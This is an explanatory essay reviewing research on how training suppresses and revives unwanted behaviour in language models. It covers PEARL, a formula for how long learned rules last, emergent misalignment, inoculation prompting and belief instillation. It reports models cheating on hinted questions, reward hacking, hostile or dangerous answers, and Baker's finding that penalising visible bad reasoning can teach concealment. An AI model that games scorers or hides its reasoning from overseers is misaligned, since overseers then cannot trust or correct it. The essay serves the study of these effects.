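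The researchers then used 1,000 other questions with hints to get rid of the cheating. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of honest reasoning that ended in the right answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it received a reward for the right answer and a penalty for the hinted one. The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model sometimes starts from the opening of an old cheating answer and receives the reward if it still reaches the right answer.

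Finally, they trained the models again, either on reasoning examples unrelated to cheating or on new examples of cheating. The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate at each stage, in per cent.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| After suppression | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Then 6,000 unrelated examples | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
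| Or 500 cheating examples | 7.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Or 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |

All three methods reduced cheating well below the original model's level. Testing at that point would have shown a gap of only 4 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and PEARL, but after training on 2,000 examples of cheating, the gap was nearly 14 points. Unrelated training also brought back some of the cheating, although nobody had rewarded it.

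Suppression did leave some resistance to retraining. The first 2,000 examples had raised cheating to 70.3 per cent, but another 2,000 after suppression raised it to only about half that or less. The comparison is rough because the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways.

He and colleagues build their explanation on an earlier finding by Xiangyu Qi and others that safety training often changes mainly the first few words of a model's answers. If something gets the model past those words, it continues much as it would have before the training. Similarly, a boy might learn never to raise his hand to his sister without learning what to do once he has raised it. PEARL trains a model to handle a harmful start as well as to avoid one.

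Showing the model what a recovery looks like doesn't seem to be enough. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on written recoveries that began from the same kind of half-finished cheating answer. Its cheating fell to 8.4 per cent, then rose to 35.4 per cent after 2,000 cheating examples, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. PEARL instead made the model produce its own recoveries and rewarded the successful ones. Its better result fits Aristotle's view that people become virtuous through practice, but PEARL also gave the model up to three times as much practice as ordinary reinforcement learning did. In a different task, PEARL still did better when the researchers matched the amount of practice.

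On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, PEARL's advantage didn't last. Supervised fine-tuning reduced cheating from 71.9 to 3.9 per cent, and PEARL reduced it to 1.6 per cent. After training on 500 new examples of cheating, both models cheated about 7.5 per cent of the time, but after 2,000 the model with supervised fine-tuning cheated less. He and colleagues suggest that the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted because its examples dealt directly with the hints. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same kind of examples had given the larger model no such advantage.

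Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the smaller model, which went on cheating 74.8 per cent of the time because it produced so few honest answers that there was little to reward. When the model was first fine-tuned briefly on honest examples, reinforcement learning reduced cheating to 1.3 per cent. Mencius thought that moral training needs an inclination to build on. Reinforcement learning similarly needs some honest answers to reward, though here the researchers could supply the first ones themselves.

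### How much experience does it take to undo a rule?

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models mathematically how long a learned rule should last. An agent repeatedly has to choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct, as when somebody asks an assistant to share a document that may be confidential. Many copies of the agent face the same choice at once, and only those whose actions the environment rewards produce further copies.

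Suppose the environment rewards completing the task 80 per cent of the time and observing the rule 20 per cent of the time. A single copy does best by always completing the task. But if every copy does this, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of the copies complete the task and 20 per cent observe the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. Brennan and colleagues therefore study an agent that learns to match these frequencies. The probability that it completes the task is

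(*α* + *k*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has met the situation, and *k* is the number of times completing the task was the rewarded choice. The numbers *α* and *β* represent the agent's tendency before any experience. If both are 1, the agent starts with a probability of one half. Brennan and colleagues call the process socialisation when the rewards come from human judgments.

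Suppose people never reward the assistant for sharing a confidential document. After ten such lessons, its probability of sharing one is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. A developer then trains it with an automatic scorer that checks only whether the document arrived. After ten of these contrary lessons, the probability rises to 11/22, or one half. The table shows the results when the assistant starts with more lessons from people.

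| Lessons from people | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of sharing after them | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Probability after 10 contrary lessons | 50% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Contrary lessons needed to reach 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Contrary lessons before a first breach is likelier than not | 4 | 12 | 37 |

Reversing ten times as much socialisation takes ten times as many contrary lessons. The last row is less reassuring, because the small risk of a breach at each contrary lesson accumulates. With ten lessons from people, the probability of no breach in four contrary lessons is 11/12 × 11/13 × 11/14 × 11/15, or about 0.45. A hundred times as much socialisation delays the first breach only about ninefold. A developer who runs many copies at once will see a first breach even sooner.

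An agent that forgets has much less protection. Suppose that each lesson closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's probability of sharing and whatever the environment has just rewarded. Even if endless lessons from people have reduced this probability to zero, seven lessons that reward sharing will raise it above one half, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 0.52. Forgetting helps when standards change, because the agent can abandon an outdated rule quickly. But the agent's good conduct lasts only while it keeps returning to people who reward that conduct.

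Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that gives fixed weights to its task and its rule. However much weight the rule has, the agent will break it for a valuable enough task. The boy would be like this if he spared his sister when fifty pence was at stake but not when fifty pounds was. The agent that learns from frequencies responds to how often people have rewarded a breach in that situation, regardless of the task's value. An evaluator could tell the two agents apart by making the task more and more valuable while keeping the breach equally serious.

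### Learned rules and built-in prohibitions

A designer could instead build in a prohibition, which makes the forbidden action impossible whatever the agent experiences. Brennan and colleagues treat this as the limit of an ever stronger starting tendency. If people again never reward sharing the document, and the situation arises 139 times, an agent with *α* and *β* both equal to 1 breaks the rule 4.5 times on average. Raising *β* to 10,000 lowers the average to 0.014. With a prohibition, the average is zero, and no later training can change that.

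The prohibition is harmful if the designer has made a mistake. If people reward sharing one time in twenty, all the copies with the prohibition disappear the first time this happens, which takes 20 encounters on average. An agent with a strong tendency against sharing still learns, though slowly. Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should build in a rule when they are sure of it, and otherwise let the agent learn. Neither approach is safe when nobody is sure of the rule and a single breach could end the whole deployment.

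Parents can't impose this kind of prohibition. When they forbid the boy to hit his sister, he can still hit her, so in the model's terms they have given him at most a strong tendency not to. The closest they can come is to make something physically impossible, for example by locking a cupboard, and people don't expect that to teach a child anything.

### Do real networks behave like the formula?

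Brennan and colleagues tested their predictions on small neural networks, which are far simpler than language models. In each situation, each network received about 139 lessons from people and then about 21 contrary ones. Where people had never rewarded breaking the rule, a network that kept retraining on its whole history ended up breaking it about 12 per cent of the time, close to the 13 per cent for an agent following the formula. Similar networks trained only on the latest lesson broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four contrary lessons.

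The cheating experiment shows that a language model's behaviour depends on more than the number of lessons of each kind. GPT-OSS-20B was trained on 1,600 questions where it was supposed to follow a hint, then 1,000 where it was supposed to ignore one, then up to 2,000 more of the first kind. If each question were one lesson, and *α* and *β* were both 1, the formula would predict a cheating rate of 3,601/4,602, or about 78 per cent. The actual rate after supervised fine-tuning was 35.5 per cent. The formula also predicts that unrelated training won't change the cheating rate, but the rate nearly doubled after such training.

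Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to find out how far their results apply to real language models, which they don't claim to have described. Their model is most useful for distinguishing how long a rule takes to reverse from how soon somebody will break it, which parents and developers can easily confuse. It is much less informative about new situations. In the model's basic form, the agent starts again from its original tendency in any situation it has never seen. The agent can do better by averaging over similar situations, but the model doesn't explain how the agent would learn which situations are similar.

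### When a narrow lesson spreads

Language models sometimes generalise far more than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code became more likely to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by expressing hostility to humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

The training examples don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became more likely to give misaligned answers. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. The result is hard to explain as the model learning a general habit of doing harm, which might account for the effect of training on bad code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd answers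 as signs of malicious intent, and that this moves it away from its usual character as a helpful assistant.

He and colleagues also tried to remove emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, another AI model judged 29.5 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions to be misaligned. In one case it suggested expired medications to a user who felt bored. Because there was no hint to target this time, the researchers used 500 general examples of safe and helpful answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.8 per cent, and PEARL, applied after a short round of such fine-tuning, reduced it to 1.0 per cent. They then trained the models on up to 18,000 more examples of insecure code. The rate rose to 14.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning but only to 1.7 per cent after PEARL. The original model, which had not been through the earlier insecure-code or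 corrective training, reached 26.5 per cent after the same training.

A model that had misbehaved and then practised recovering was harder to corrupt than one that had never misbehaved. We would expect the opposite if a suppressed disposition always remained ready to re-emerge.

### Asking for the behaviour one doesn't want

Tan and colleagues found a way to limit how far a trained habit generalises. They took short mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these examples also used Spanish and capitals on other topics. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training. A model trained this way answered in English, though often still in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

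This technique, called inoculation prompting, also works against emergent misalignment. When the training examples of insecure code came with an instruction telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant, the model still learned to write insecure code. But when tested without the instruction, it was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The same instruction worked for the unpopular tastes. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect.

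Tan and colleagues think this happens because the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the instruction already gives the model a reason to answer in Spanish, training doesn't have to change the model's general tendencies much to produce Spanish answers. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate the name Alice with answers in capitals. An instruction that relied on such an association did not limit what the model learned until the model had acquired the association.

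This resembles one explanation of the experiments with mild and severe threats, which is that a child who can attribute his restraint to a severe threat has less reason to change his mind about the toy. Developers apply the same principle when they supply an outside reason for behaviour they don't want to last. But the principle seems to apply to good behaviour too. If every kind answer in training came with an instruction to be kind, the model might become kind mainly when instructed. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters* that inoculation can weaken traits that developers want to keep.

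They also report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation in 2025 while training models by reinforcement learning under realistic conditions. Some models learn to score highly by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task properly, and this too can lead to wider misbehaviour. Inoculation reduced that wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent.

### Good behaviour that depends on the situation

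A model can pass the usual safety tests and still misbehave when a conversation resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three ways of preventing or removing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation. All three often reduced misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, sometimes eliminating it, but the models still misbehaved when the conversation contained cues from the harmful examples. Even with those cues, misbehaviour was often rarer than in untreated models.

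The cues can be hard to predict. Riché and colleagues found that an inoculated model may misbehave in response to an instruction that only shares keywords with the one used in training, or even contradicts it. Tan and colleagues found that the statement "You write insecure code" could bring back general misbehaviour, although that statement is only about code.

Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with a removable set of extra weights. They train these weights to produce the bad behaviour, attach them during the rest of the training, and then discard them. In their tests, this left fewer unexpected cues and also worked for behaviour that no instruction could reliably produce, such as hate speech from a model that refused to write any. The method's overall advantage is less certain because the results varied a lot between tests.

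These models fail the transfer test, because their good behaviour doesn't extend to every situation where it should. They are like a former smoker who never thinks of cigarettes at work but wants one as soon as he walks into his old pub. The old behaviour returns in its old form, so the models don't show a forbidden aim being pursued through a respectable outlet, though a defender of the disguise claim might see them as good examples of it because the fault survives where an inspector doesn't look.

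Another finding comes closer to disguise. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad reasoning that overseers can see may lead it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This fits the argument from blocked outlets, in which a person's conscience removes only what it recognises. But in the model, training does the removing, so concealment doesn't require a desire that keeps pressing for an outlet.

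### From reactions to beliefs

The effects of training can also spread in a more orderly way. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on a theory by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck. He held that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", affects a person's immediate reactions, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope with them. The researchers asked whether a model trained only on the immediate reactions would also acquire the core belief and its other effects.

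Researchers trained ten models, each time on about 340 short first-person replies written from one of six beliefs. The beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. The replies were about everyday events such as a late bus, and almost never named the belief. The researchers then tested the models on 96 situations, each with six possible replies, and recorded which reply each model gave the highest probability. On the kinds of question the training hadn't covered, that reply matched the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent before training.

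The models had learned these replies while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers gave them no role, or told them to act as a helpful assistant, between 44 and 88 per cent of the shift remained. The shift also affected other tasks. Models trained on the incapable replies knew about as many facts as models trained on the capable ones, but they chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Models trained to react as if they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

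The size of the shift varied with whose reactions the sentences expressed. In one model, it was 22.0 percentage points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. This recalls the suggestion that a boy learns more by helping his sister up than by watching somebody else do it. But the formats differed in other ways too, and the shift was smaller when the sentences appeared in a first-person diary of thoughts than when they appeared as Sam's thoughts.

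This is the best evidence here that training on particular responses can produce a general disposition. But Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and some of the pattern looks cruder than a human belief. In one model, much of the shift came from giving such replies more readily in any situation. Once the researchers allowed for this, the remaining shift was small and no longer specific to the trained belief. They also didn't test whether the beliefs would survive long conversations or contrary evidence. And a model's belief that it is incapable is not a moral value, although learning to react like a kind person might change a model in a similar way.

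Developers already train models on written principles and on descriptions of the character they should have. Like parents, they have to decide whether to give a bare rule or explain it. An experiment could compare the two by training one copy of a model on a rule and another on the same rule with its reasons, using equally long texts and the same number of examples. Researchers would then test both copies in situations the rule doesn't mention, and again after training that rewards breaking it. If reasons help a rule to generalise, the second copy should do better in the new situations. It might not resist the later training any better, because a value that generalises doesn't necessarily last.

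### Where the comparison with repression fails

When an unwanted behaviour returns after training, it does so because someone has trained the model further or given it a cue. This differs from repression in Freud's theory, in which a repressed wish presses constantly for satisfaction. If nobody trains a language model for a year, its weights stay the same, and so does its probability of cheating on a given question.

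The training that removed the behaviour may also have altered the weights only slightly, or only in ways that affect the start of an answer. A little more training can then undo the change, even if nothing in the model was pushing to restore the old behaviour. So the return of an old behaviour doesn't by itself show that a drive survived. The same caution applies when a person relapses, although people, unlike stored models, have bodies that can make them hungry or angry when nobody is training them.

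The comparison has other limits. Aristotle's test of good character is whether a person enjoys acting well, and researchers can't apply it to a model that may enjoy nothing. Language models also aren't independent evidence about human psychology, because they learn from text that people wrote. Wu and colleagues point out that the models may have absorbed how people's beliefs organise what they say and do. A model that behaves as Beck's theory predicts may therefore be reproducing a human pattern without having anything like the human mechanism.

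But researchers can look inside a model in a way that they can't look inside a child. Wu and colleagues found a consistent change in a model's internal activity after training on a belief. Adding this change to a model that hadn't had the training reproduced up to 30 to 60 per cent of the training's effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal states that different instructions produce in inoculated models. The suppressed behaviour came back more strongly when a state was closer to the one produced by the original inoculation instruction. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in the instructions' wording did. Developers might eventually use such measurements to find a surviving disposition before it shows in the model's behaviour.
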